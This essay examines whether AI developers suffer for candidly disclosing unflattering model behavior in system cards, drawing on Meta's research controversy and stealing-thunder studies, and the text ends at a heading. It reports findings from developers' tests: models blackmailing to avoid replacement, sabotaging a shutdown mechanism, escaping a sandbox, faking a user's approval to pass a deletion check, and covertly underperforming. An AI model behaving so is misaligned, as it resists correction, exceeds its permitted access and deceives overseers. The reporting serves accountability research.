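# The penalty for candor when AI developers disclose unflattering model behavior

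## System cards and the behavior they report

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the developer's tests, the model's behavior, the remaining risks and the safeguards added. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish system cards with most major releases. Some include findings that make the developer look bad, such as that a model flattered users at the expense of the truth (sycophancy), lied about finished work, or escaped the environment testers had confined it to. Bad press, lawsuits and official investigations can follow. People in AI governance disagree about whether these consequences lead developers to disclose less. The question matters because outsiders learn much of what they know about these models from the developers.

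### From model cards to system cards

System cards go back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which a group made up mostly of Google researchers presented at a conference in January 2019. They suggested that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Their main concern was fairness. Commercial face recognition had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and such errors came to light only after the systems were in use. A model card would have nine sections, from intended use to ethical considerations, and would break down performance by groups such as sex, race and age. The example cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

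Under the proposal, cards were not meant to force anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. Mitchell and colleagues also thought that if cards became standard, people choosing a model could compare the candidates, which might give developers a reason to supply the details.

*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces the use of the term. Meta published what it called system cards in 2022, starting with one for Instagram's feed ranking, because a product may combine many models with rules and design choices that no single model's card can describe. OpenAI later used the name for its report on GPT-4. More than fifty experts had helped attack and assess that model, and OpenAI warned that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. Usage still varies, and Google DeepMind calls its comparable documents model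 cards.

### What a card of 2026 contains

These documents have grown from one or two pages to the length of a book. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some. It also publishes a risk report, on a separate schedule, that covers all of its models.

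OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven statements about the safety of the launch. Most are favorable, but in one OpenAI discloses that Astra is harder than its predecessor to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. OpenAI revises the document online, and within a month of publication the change log had six entries, including a correction to health-test scores after a misconfigured evaluation and a fuller account of what the alignment tests cannot establish.

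Developers share no common format for documenting models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five frontier models with 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A reader who wants to know whether two companies found the same fault may therefore struggle to tell whether both looked for it.

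Buyers often rely on a system card's results instead of running their own tests, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. Policymakers, safety researchers and journalists also read the cards, and independent reviewers go through them claim by claim. *GPT-6 Astra*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had drawn several unjustified conclusions from its own alignment evidence.

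### The alignment assessment

Much of the embarrassing material in a system card is in the alignment assessment. This is a set of tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends, including tests for deception and for harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, included a detailed alignment assessment "for the first time". It took up about thirty pages.

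Staff looked for hidden goals, deceptive reasoning, sycophancy, sabotage of safeguards and attempts to hide dangerous abilities. They examined the final Opus 4 model and versions saved during training. They interviewed the model by hand and automatically, placed it in simulated situations where it could misbehave, and reviewed its behavior during training and in pilot use.

Anthropic reported little evidence of systematic deception and no serious sycophancy in Opus 4, but it also reported that the model would often resort to blackmail in a contrived scenario that threatened it with replacement. It said that the model, when given access to a command line and told to take initiative, might lock users out of systems or email journalists about apparent wrongdoing. Early versions had readily planned terrorist attacks on request. Anthropic fixed that problem in part by restoring a training dataset,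 and it disclosed that its own staff had left the dataset out by accident.

The card also included unfavorable findings from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, which Anthropic had hired to examine an early version. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied before and advised against deploying that version at all. Anthropic replied that the version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, a fault it later reduced, and that the test scenarios were artificial. It judged that the final model showed concerning behavior in many respects but posed no major new risk. It called the exercise a pilot and conceded that hidden goals are by definition hard to test for.

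By September 2026 the assessment had grown to nearly fifty pages. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its newest model misbehaved slightly more than Claude Opus 5 in an automated audit, and that it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The company also acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught recent incidents.

### Where unflattering findings come from

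An unflattering finding is a true result about a model's behavior that makes the model or its developer look worse. Where the behavior took place determines who else could have learned of it.

Some findings come from tests in which the testers invent the situation. OpenAI built simulated workplaces where a model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and ought to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. In another test, OpenAI picked the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Nobody is harmed in such tests, and if the developer keeps the result to itself, outsiders may never hear of it. The percentages also depend on how hard the testers push. OpenAI published Sol's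 figures in its report on Astra, where they also serve as evidence of progress, so disclosing them there presumably hurt the company less.

Other findings concern behavior in real use. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and in one case a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 passed the check by inventing a quotation from the user. Anthropic reported such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A paying customer who encounters this behavior can complain publicly, whether or not the developer discloses it.

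Accidents also happen during testing, when a model reaches systems that were not part of the test. An outside partner of Anthropic had confined Fable 5.1 to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its records and found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, and nothing outside the evaluation changed. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI mentions repeatedly in the Astra card, was far more serious because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. When an accident harms another company, that company may disclose it before the developer does.

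### Ways of saying less

A developer that wants fewer such findings in public has several options, and none of them requires a lie.

The simplest way to avoid the penalty is to leave a finding out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, warns of "file-drawer" risks, where tests are run but never published, and asks evaluators which legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited what they released. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that environmental impact had become a sensitive topic and that firms afraid to "look bad" left it out of their reports.

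Omissions can be hard to judge even in a long and frank document. Before publishing the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal messages. The resulting review described the draft as accurate and unusually candid but questioned the selection of incidents, because staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two similar observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two and considered neither as concerning as the incident it did report. Readers cannot check this explanation, and they know about the gap only because Anthropic published the review.

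A developer can also word the finding vaguely, or delay the report so that people adopt the model before they can read about its faults. Reuel and colleagues built a scale to measure vagueness. A report scored 0 on a topic if it contained nothing, 1 for a bare mention such as "we check for this", 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The average was 0.72 across 186 reports by developers and 2.62 for evaluations by outsiders. The topics were social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, so the scores do not measure candor about deception or blackmail. Samadi describes a subtler kind of vagueness, in which fluent wording makes a narrow benchmark result sound like a general conclusion about safety.

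A developer can also treat a release as too minor for a card of its own. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI published only its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), saying that its safety approach was largely the same as before. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, only Thinking had a card. The LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* objected that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and cyberattacks. In the card for the next version, GPT-5.5, OpenAI explained that the Pro variant is the same underlying model with more computation running in parallel, so the ordinary version's results are "strong proxies", and that it tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. The disagreement is about how much danger the extra computation adds, which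 is difficult to settle without running the tests.

Finally, a developer can decline to run the test, which leaves it with nothing to disclose. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Developers can also have good reasons to skip tests. Anthropic may omit its most laborious investigations for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk.

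In an automated review of 50 models' public documentation, Mamirov and colleagues found that deception was the safety topic with the largest gaps, ahead of hallucination and child safety, although all three carried equal weight in the scoring. The explanations they offer are mostly practical. Documentation takes staff and time, details can help competitors, teams do not coordinate, and no authoritative standard specifies what to include. Fear of bad publicity would produce the same pattern. Developers may also disclose privately what they leave out of public documents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public system cards from the confidential reports that the European Union's code of practice and new laws in California and New York call for.

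### Penalties for conduct and penalties for candor

Several groups can penalize a developer for what it publishes. Journalists can build a critical story from a card, as Transformer, a publication about AI, did in September 2026 when it quoted OpenAI's statement that it would probably be unable to catch Astra covertly underperforming on tests. Users can leave, and business customers can buy from someone else. Regulators can demand documents, open investigations or impose fines. Courts can order compensation, and a plaintiff may use the developer's own report as evidence. Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the model card, wrote that it should serve people affected by a model, who might use the card "to pursue remedies".

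Not all of these losses are penalties for candor. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* noted that users were reportedly leaving ChatGPT for rival chatbots during a controversy over the company's contract with the US Department of Defense. If the contract drove them away, they were punishing OpenAI for its conduct rather than for a safety disclosure.

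The penalty for candor is the harm a developer suffers because it disclosed a finding, beyond what the conduct itself would have brought. If a company's agent deletes a customer's records, the company owes the customer compensation no matter how the facts become known, and that compensation is a penalty for conduct. If the company then publishes a full account, and a regulator investigates the company at length while ignoring a rival that has published nothing and whose agents delete records just as often, the extra burden is a penalty for candor. It results from asymmetric scrutiny, which is closer or harsher attention to a developer that discloses a problem than to one that has the same problem and stays silent.

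In real cases, the penalty for a model's behavior is usually hard to separate from the penalty for disclosing it. A buyer who reads that a model is less honest under pressure and picks a competitor is responding sensibly to true information about the product. But if the competitor's model has the same weakness and its developer never mentioned it, the first developer has lost a sale because it was honest. The two penalties are especially hard to separate when the behavior appeared in an artificial test, because without the disclosure the public would often have had nothing to react to. The natural way to measure the penalty for candor is to compare a developer that disclosed a problem with one that had the same problem and kept quiet, but the second developer is hard to find because it kept quiet.

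## The case that candor is punished and breeds silence

In May 2025, the week after Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4, Sharon Goldman (2025) of Fortune asked in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* whether such openness could backfire. Headlines had announced that the model would scheme and blackmail, and some people on social media pointed out that the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought this could well make other companies "less forthcoming about their models' creepy behavior to avoid backlash". But before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product for Anthropic's AI platform, had told her that sharing the company's safety standards would put pressure on all the labs to improve.

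Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post about the same launch, *Claude 4 You*, collected dozens of reactions from social media. In one, David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, asked readers to imagine that only one car company publicly tracked how many people its cars killed or injured. That company "would look monstrously unsafe", he wrote, though buyers couldn't know whether its cars were worse than anyone else's. He added that it would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number, so he was not advising companies to stop counting. In reality, the police record fatal crashes regardless of who built the car, so a carmaker gains little by refusing to count, whereas an AI developer may hold the only record of a model misbehaving in its own tests.

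### From backlash to silence

A developer can choose not to look for bad behavior in its models, or not to publish what it finds. When Anthropic did both, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called it a voluntary alarm. He told critics to stop attacking the company over it "unless you never want to hear any interesting observations from AI companies". He argued that punishment changes only what a company is able to change. In his view, no developer knows how to remove such behavior from a model, so anger about it can only teach the developer to hide it. He thought it fair to attack Anthropic for building more powerful AI at all, and suggested that people angry about the findings should ask why OpenAI had not reported similar ones.

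Yudkowsky's premise is open to dispute, because OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest that developers can make some kinds of misbehavior much rarer. If so, criticism might push a company to fix problems. Yudkowsky expected training against misbehavior to suppress only the visible kind and produce models that conceal it better. Either way, leaving a finding out of a report is easier than fixing the behavior.

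Once the finding is public, it tends to lose its context. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, summarized the Opus 4 card in a thread of short posts. One post warned against telling the model to "take initiative" while giving it real tools. The next said that if the model thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out. People quoted the second post out of context, and two hostile replies drew more than a million views each. Bowman reworded the post to include the conditions and later deleted it. One critic presented the deletion as breaking news.

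Some readers concluded that Anthropic had wanted the model to behave this way. One commenter on the 2025 LessWrong post *On closed door AI safety research* compared the model to a car that refuses to start when the parking meter has run out, so that the driver gets a ticket. Another pointed out that Anthropic's card listed the behavior among "concerning extremes". Anthropic bears some responsibility for the drama, though. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a member of its alignment team telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people".

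Readers then compare the model with rivals they have heard nothing about. One user announced that he was leaving Anthropic for another service. He conceded that OpenAI might be doing the same thing, but wrote, "I only KNOW about Anthropic, hence my decision to avoid them". A developer who posts as Theo soon got OpenAI's o4-mini to report its user in a similar setup, after about fifteen minutes of trying, and then xAI's Grok 3 mini. The journalist Kelsey Piper did it with OpenAI's o3. These informal trials don't show how often each model would do it, but they suggest that the departing user was heading for products with the same fault, which makes his departure a clear penalty for candor. Nobody has counted how many customers reasoned as he did.

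Such a report also benefits few people. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said the people who need this information are those trying to keep track of the technology, "a minority in the world". A developer can therefore lose the goodwill of a large audience and gain only the gratitude of this minority.

Competing labs are watching how people react to these disclosures. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, guessed that other models behaved much like Claude and predicted that "now more labs will hide results". When Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praised Anthropic's reporting as very helpful to researchers at other labs, someone replied, "Then why don't you do it?"

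Goldman's examples of companies already saying less are weaker evidence than they look, because both came before the reaction to Opus 4 and cannot have been caused by it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a card for it, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both decisions also drew criticism, but it was about missing paperwork, which is harder for the public to picture than a chatbot that blackmails people.

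The final step happens inside the company that made the disclosure. *On closed door AI safety research* distinguishes safety researchers from the legal, communications, strategy and leadership staff who decide what to release, and suggests that worries about publicity mostly affect the second group. After a week of bad publicity, those staff have a concrete case to cite when they review the next draft. Jeffrey Emanuel, a critic of Bowman's post, wrote that if he ran Anthropic he would have fired Bowman immediately and issued an apology. Yudkowsky remarked that the public had heard about the findings partly because Anthropic did not yet have a policy against such posts.

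### What Meta did after the 2021 leaks

Meta, then called Facebook, is the best-documented example of a technology company reconsidering research that had embarrassed it. On September 14, 2021, The Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents leaked by an employee, Frances Haugen. In one study, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to their distress at times when they were already unhappy with their bodies. The next day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg emailed his top deputies to ask whether the company should "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues".

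The email became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Lauren Feiner of The Verge described it in *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. In it, Zuckerberg made much of the argument above from the perspective of a company under attack. He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, which "makes it seem like there's more of that behavior on our platforms". He thought YouTube was deliberately ignoring its problems. He also complained that the media would use Meta's research to say the company was doing too little, when it deserved credit for studying the problems.

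Apple was a poor example for Zuckerberg to choose. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* objected that Apple does not run a social network and that iMessage is an encrypted messaging service. A rival that publishes nothing may have less to report, and a company upset about its own bad press is not the best judge of whether it does.

Several executives wanted the research to continue. Javier Olivan called it "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting it to areas where Meta could see a clear link between its products and the problem. Guy Rosen drew up options ranging from centralizing the teams that studied sensitive topics, which would make access easier to control, to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives chose to centralize. They planned to announce this shortly after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress,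 until Mosseri objected that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something". In October 2021, however, Fortune (2021) quoted Zuckerberg as saying publicly that the company had "an open culture" that encouraged research on its work.

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company had gone much further. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn told a Senate subcommittee that after Haugen's disclosures, researchers on sensitive subjects had to submit plans, data and reports to an assigned legal partner for approval at every stage. He said Meta controlled which topics and questions they could pursue, and softened or erased findings afterward. In one of his studies of virtual reality headsets, 47% of women said that harm they experienced in VR caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of men. According to Sattizahn,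 Meta then removed the questions about emotional harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" to know. He said it also told him to describe the harms he found as a problem of the whole industry and not to single out Meta. That instruction would make sense if Meta feared being the only company publicly linked to figures on these harms.

Cayce Savage gave a similar account in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025). She led research on young users of the headsets while Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10. She says the legal team never let her study anyone under 13, so she looked for evidence of harm in public app reviews. According to an internal document, the company now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations". Savage says Meta's lawyers told her the purpose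 was to "mitigate risk" to the company.

Meta denied the allegations. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said they rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). She said the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since early 2022. Meta also said that its lawyers gave advice but never edited results, and that the changes after 2021 were meant to make research accurate. Sattizahn had accused the company of ordering him to erase evidence that children in Germany had received sexual demands. Meta replied that any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy law. Savage answered that the researchers had been interviewing a mother with her consent. Savage also said that an approved study may never take place, as happened with a project on checking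 users' ages.

Both sides agree that Meta changed its research process after the leaks and that lawyers advised on the work, but they disagree about whether the lawyers suppressed findings. Sattizahn's surveys, run after the changes, show that Meta was still measuring harm. Further testimony has since supported the researchers. *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that Meta had limited who inside the company could see a large study of young Instagram users and had not published its findings. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that people expect leaks to force a change, but "The opposite is more likely", according to a letter Senator Charles Grassley sent to the company.

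The Meta case is seriously limited as a precedent for system cards because Meta had not volunteered the findings, and it later paid partly for the gap between what its research found and what it told the public. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled users about safety, and Northeastern University put the resulting penalty at $375 million. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that Brian Boland, a former executive who testified in that trial and another in Los Angeles, told CNBC that the internal findings seemed to contradict the way Meta portrayed itself. Meta would have been harder to accuse of hiding the research if it had published it, but a cautious lawyer could also conclude from the verdict that it is safer not to do the research.

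### Fear, haste or indifference

Nobody has produced an email like Zuckerberg's from an AI developer, and a thin system card could also mean that the staff ran out of time or that the leadership didn't care. *On closed door AI safety research* warns that companies may hoard safety work for commercial reasons, but it acknowledges that ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write up minor results, probably explain most of what goes unpublished.

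It is hard to find a current or former employee who says publicly that fear of headlines changed a particular system card. The closest example is the person who told Reuel and colleagues that firms left environmental impact out of their reports because they were afraid to look bad. In the post *On closed door AI safety research*, a former OpenAI policy researcher described a growing number of hurdles to publication and said it was much harder to get approval for "publishing a problem without also publishing a solution". Another former employee recalled that OpenAI's since-disbanded Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. The post also cites a Financial Times article in which former Google DeepMind researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. A senior Anthropic researcher said colleagues were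 "generally very free to publish things" if a result was worth the effort of writing up. Most of this testimony is anonymous, and it concerns research papers more than system cards.

People who hold the pessimistic view can reply that fear need not be the main motive. If developers already tend to publish thin model cards out of haste and indifference, a public backlash makes it harder for staff to argue for fuller ones, even if nobody orders a cover-up. Silence is also safe partly because outsiders cannot tell these motives apart. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* pointed out that for weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was unclear whether Google had done any safety testing at all. Zuckerberg's email came to light more than four years after he wrote it, and only because a state had sued. If an AI developer's executives wrote something similar in 2025, the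 public would probably not have seen it yet.

That reply also makes the view difficult to refute, since its supporters can explain away any lack of evidence. Developers' later conduct is a better test. Yudkowsky predicted that the backlash would make people less likely to hear about such findings next time. So far that has not happened at Anthropic, whose alignment assessments have grown longer since Opus 4 and still include embarrassing results. But Anthropic's record does not address Goldman's worry, which was about the other companies.

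## The case that candor pays and silence costs more

Anthropic argues for publishing unflattering findings because it hopes they will put pressure on rival labs. Michael Gerstenhaber, speaking to Goldman, called this pressure a "race to the top". Customers and journalists who have seen one developer's test results can ask its rivals for theirs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the strategy again in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that showing how to build the technology responsibly can "raise the bar for the entire industry", and that this works much better if the company doing it is at the frontier. But he was defending a list of steps, including Anthropic's extensive reports and cards, that had been "very costly to us commercially". The race to the top therefore gives companies a reason to accept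 the penalty for candor, but little reason to doubt that it exists. The strategy can succeed even if the first company to disclose loses money, as long as that company stays competitive and others follow.

Defenders of candor also need to show that a company is better off disclosing a problem than keeping quiet about it. Goldman argued that hiding problems found in testing would "breed mistrust" and slow the adoption of AI. She also gave an example of bad news coming out anyway. Just after OpenAI launched a website of safety results, the outside group Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI got the bad publicity without any credit for having found the problem.

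### Experiments on "stealing thunder"

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing bad news about oneself before somebody else does. The early research concerned trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave 257 students one of three versions of an assault case. In one version, damaging evidence about the defendant never came up; in another, the prosecutor raised it; and in the third, the defense attorney raised it before the prosecutor could. Another 148 students heard a negligence case with the same three variations. In both cases, the evidence did significantly less damage when the side it hurt revealed it first, apparently because that side then seemed more credible.

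Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, tested the same idea with companies. In their study, 65 students at a Dutch university read a news story about a fictitious drug maker whose cholesterol drug could cause headaches. Some read that the company had announced the side effect at its own press conference, and the others read that an outside agency had discovered it. Everyone could then order a free health-check CD-ROM from the company. Of the 34 students who read that the company had come forward, 20 (59%) ordered it, compared with 4 of the other 31 (13%). The difference is very large, but the sample was small, and ordering a free CD-ROM commits a customer to much less than signing a software contract does.

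In two further experiments, about a chemical spill in the Rhine and an insurer that wrongly rejected claims, companies with a bad reputation benefited from coming forward, but for companies with a good one it made no difference who broke the news. On this evidence, confessing first would help distrusted developers most and do little for those the public already trusts.

Other research suggests that the content of a confession matters. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, ran six experiments about a politician or doctor who had done something wrong. Participants found him more trustworthy if he also explained why he was coming forward or how he had discovered the problem. System cards normally explain how the developer found a fault, so developers should benefit from this effect. The experiments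 offer less support for the vague wording many developers use.

Stealing thunder may also reduce press coverage. *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012) reviews an experiment in which journalists read about a political candidate who owed $300,000 in child support. They found the story less interesting when the candidate had revealed the debt himself. In a comparison of four real sex scandals, including those of Tiger Woods and David Letterman, the people who spoke first also received much less coverage. But when participants in another experiment wrote the story themselves, they wrote more about the politician who confessed, perhaps because it was unusual for a politician to confess. It was also unusual in May 2025 for a company to announce that its product had attempted blackmail, and the announcement got plenty of coverage.

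The experiments also leave out competition. Fennis and Stroebe's students could order the CD-ROM or decline it, but they could not order one from a rival that had said nothing about its own side effects. The user who left Anthropic for another service had that option. A company can therefore look honest to everyone who reads its disclosure and still lose customers to a competitor that disclosed nothing.

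### How investors treat bad news

Investors compare companies and have money at stake. The most encouraging study for defenders of candor is Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*. It covers S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2008, when disclosing carbon emissions was voluntary. Each additional thousand metric tons of emissions was associated with a $212,000 drop in a company's value. Yet the median company that disclosed its emissions, worth about $16 billion, was worth about $2.3 billion more than comparable companies that did not. Matsumura and colleagues concluded that investors penalized every company for its emissions and further penalized those that did not disclose them.

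They corrected for companies choosing whether to disclose, but such corrections cannot rule out that well-run companies are both more valuable and more open. Applying the result to AI is a bigger problem. The companies reported to an organization that collects emissions data for hundreds of institutional investors, who could see which companies had supplied none. Investors can also roughly estimate a power company's emissions from the kind of business it runs. Someone reading a system card often cannot tell whether the developer ran a particular test, let alone guess the result.

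A company that expects poor earnings can warn investors early or wait for the scheduled announcement. *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts* (Rees and Twedt, 2010) cites a 1995 study by Kasznik and Lev, which found that shares fell further in total at companies that warned than at those that kept quiet. *Is Openness Penalized?* (Tucker, 2007) showed that the companies that warned also tended to have more bad news of other kinds, and the penalty disappeared once Tucker allowed for this. The same problem could distort comparisons between AI developers, since a company that attracts criticism after a frank report may have had more unflattering behavior to report.

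Tucker found neither a penalty nor a reward for candor on average, even though conditions favored it because the silent companies were going to publish their earnings soon anyway. Some companies may benefit from candor. Church and Donker (2010), in *Profit warnings*, studied 149 companies listed in Amsterdam and found that more detailed warnings helped the share prices of those that had to issue several in a row.

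The strongest evidence against the optimists comes from companies that had to correct their accounts because of serious irregularities. Insurance Journal (2009) reported on a study of such corrections between 1997 and 2002. All the companies disclosed their corrections, but their shares fell less when the news was harder to find. Over three days, shares fell 8.3% relative to the market when the correction was in the headline of a press release, 4% when it was in the body of an earnings release, and 1.5% when it was in a footnote. Companies that played down the news were also less likely to be sued for securities fraud. An AI developer faces a similar choice between mentioning a finding deep in a 200-page system card and having an employee describe it in a short public post, as Sam Bowman did.

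### Anthropic's sales since Opus 4

Anthropic has published more embarrassing material about its models than most companies would, and its business has grown quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025, six months after the blackmail headlines. It estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on large language models, up from 12% in 2023, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Axios reported in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), using data from the corporate-card company Ramp, that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. The technology site AlgeriaTech put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

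These figures show that a company can survive a notorious system card. They can't show whether candor helped or slowed Anthropic's growth, because nobody can observe how much it would have sold if it had kept quiet. Its growth also has other good explanations. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and the Menlo survey put its share of spending on AI for coding at 54%.

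The same caution applies to bad quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blamed unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and concerns about how Anthropic retains customers' data, and mentioned claims that summer is a slow season. The revenue figure is no better evidence that the year's embarrassing disclosures also hurt growth than earlier growth is for the optimists' view.

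Anthropic's customers may also be unusually tolerant of unflattering disclosures. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and counted more than 1,000 customers with annual contracts above $1 million. A company paying that much can assign staff to read a system card and test the model on its own work. A developer that depends on consumers, who are more likely to see only the headline, could fare worse after publishing the same result.

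Some critics suspect that there is no penalty because alarming findings advertise a powerful product. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that both companies issued dire warnings about AI as they sought capital and prepared to list their shares. But Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the reporter that talk of future catastrophe is more comfortable for the industry because it draws attention away from problems such as uncontrolled hacking incidents. If she is right, general alarm can help a company while specific unflattering findings, such as Fable 5.1 inventing a user's approval, still hurt it. Anthropic's prospectus is ambiguous evidence, since companies have to list their risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought it contained perhaps the wildest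 risk disclosures ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought it downplayed the danger. Suspicion of marketing can also reduce the benefit of candor. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) described an experiment in which stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them.

### The chance of being found out

Most stealing-thunder research compares confessing with being exposed, but a developer may expect to avoid both, and this is the main weakness in the case for candor. Kotowski's *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (2004) reviewed the trial and election studies that also included the case where the damaging information never came out. It found a common pattern in which people did best when the information stayed hidden, less well when they revealed it themselves, and worst when someone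 else exposed them. One dating study seemed to be an exception, though Struthers and McMinn report that its differences were not statistically significant. In that study, 70% of participants agreed to a date with someone who admitted having a sexually transmitted disease, and 60% agreed when the subject never came up.

Whether to confess therefore depends on the chance of exposure as well as the harm it would do. Suppose that disclosing a finding would cost a developer $10 million in lost business, and that having someone else expose it would cost $50 million. Disclosure is then cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above one in five. Supporters of candor can point to an election study in Kotowski's review, in which a candidate who admitted to a scandal did almost as well as if there had been no scandal. If confessing does that little harm, even a small chance of exposure is enough to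 justify it. Fennis and Stroebe thought the most important factor in a company's decision was probably its confidence that it could keep the secret, but they called companies' estimates of this "notoriously unreliable".

The chance that outsiders will discover a model's unflattering behavior themselves varies a great deal by finding. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, as Palisade did with o3, but outsiders could not have tested the early versions of Opus 4 that planned terrorist attacks, because those never went on sale.

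Exposure may also hurt a company less than the experiments suggest. Fennis and Stroebe argue that exposure does extra damage partly because people assume the company was hiding something. Palisade's test showed what o3 would do but could not show whether OpenAI already knew. To prove concealment, an outsider would need a leaked document, a witness or a court order, as in Meta's case. A developer that never ran the test has no results to leak and can truthfully say it did not know.

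## When it pays to conceal bad news

When a company keeps bad news secret, people may still infer it from the company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, such inferences push a seller to disclose everything, even if nobody would otherwise discover the truth. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI developers, they would gain nothing by keeping quiet about a bad test result. It can fail if disclosure is costly, if outsiders don't know whether the company has anything to disclose, or if they aren't suspicious enough of silence.

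### How silence gives a seller away

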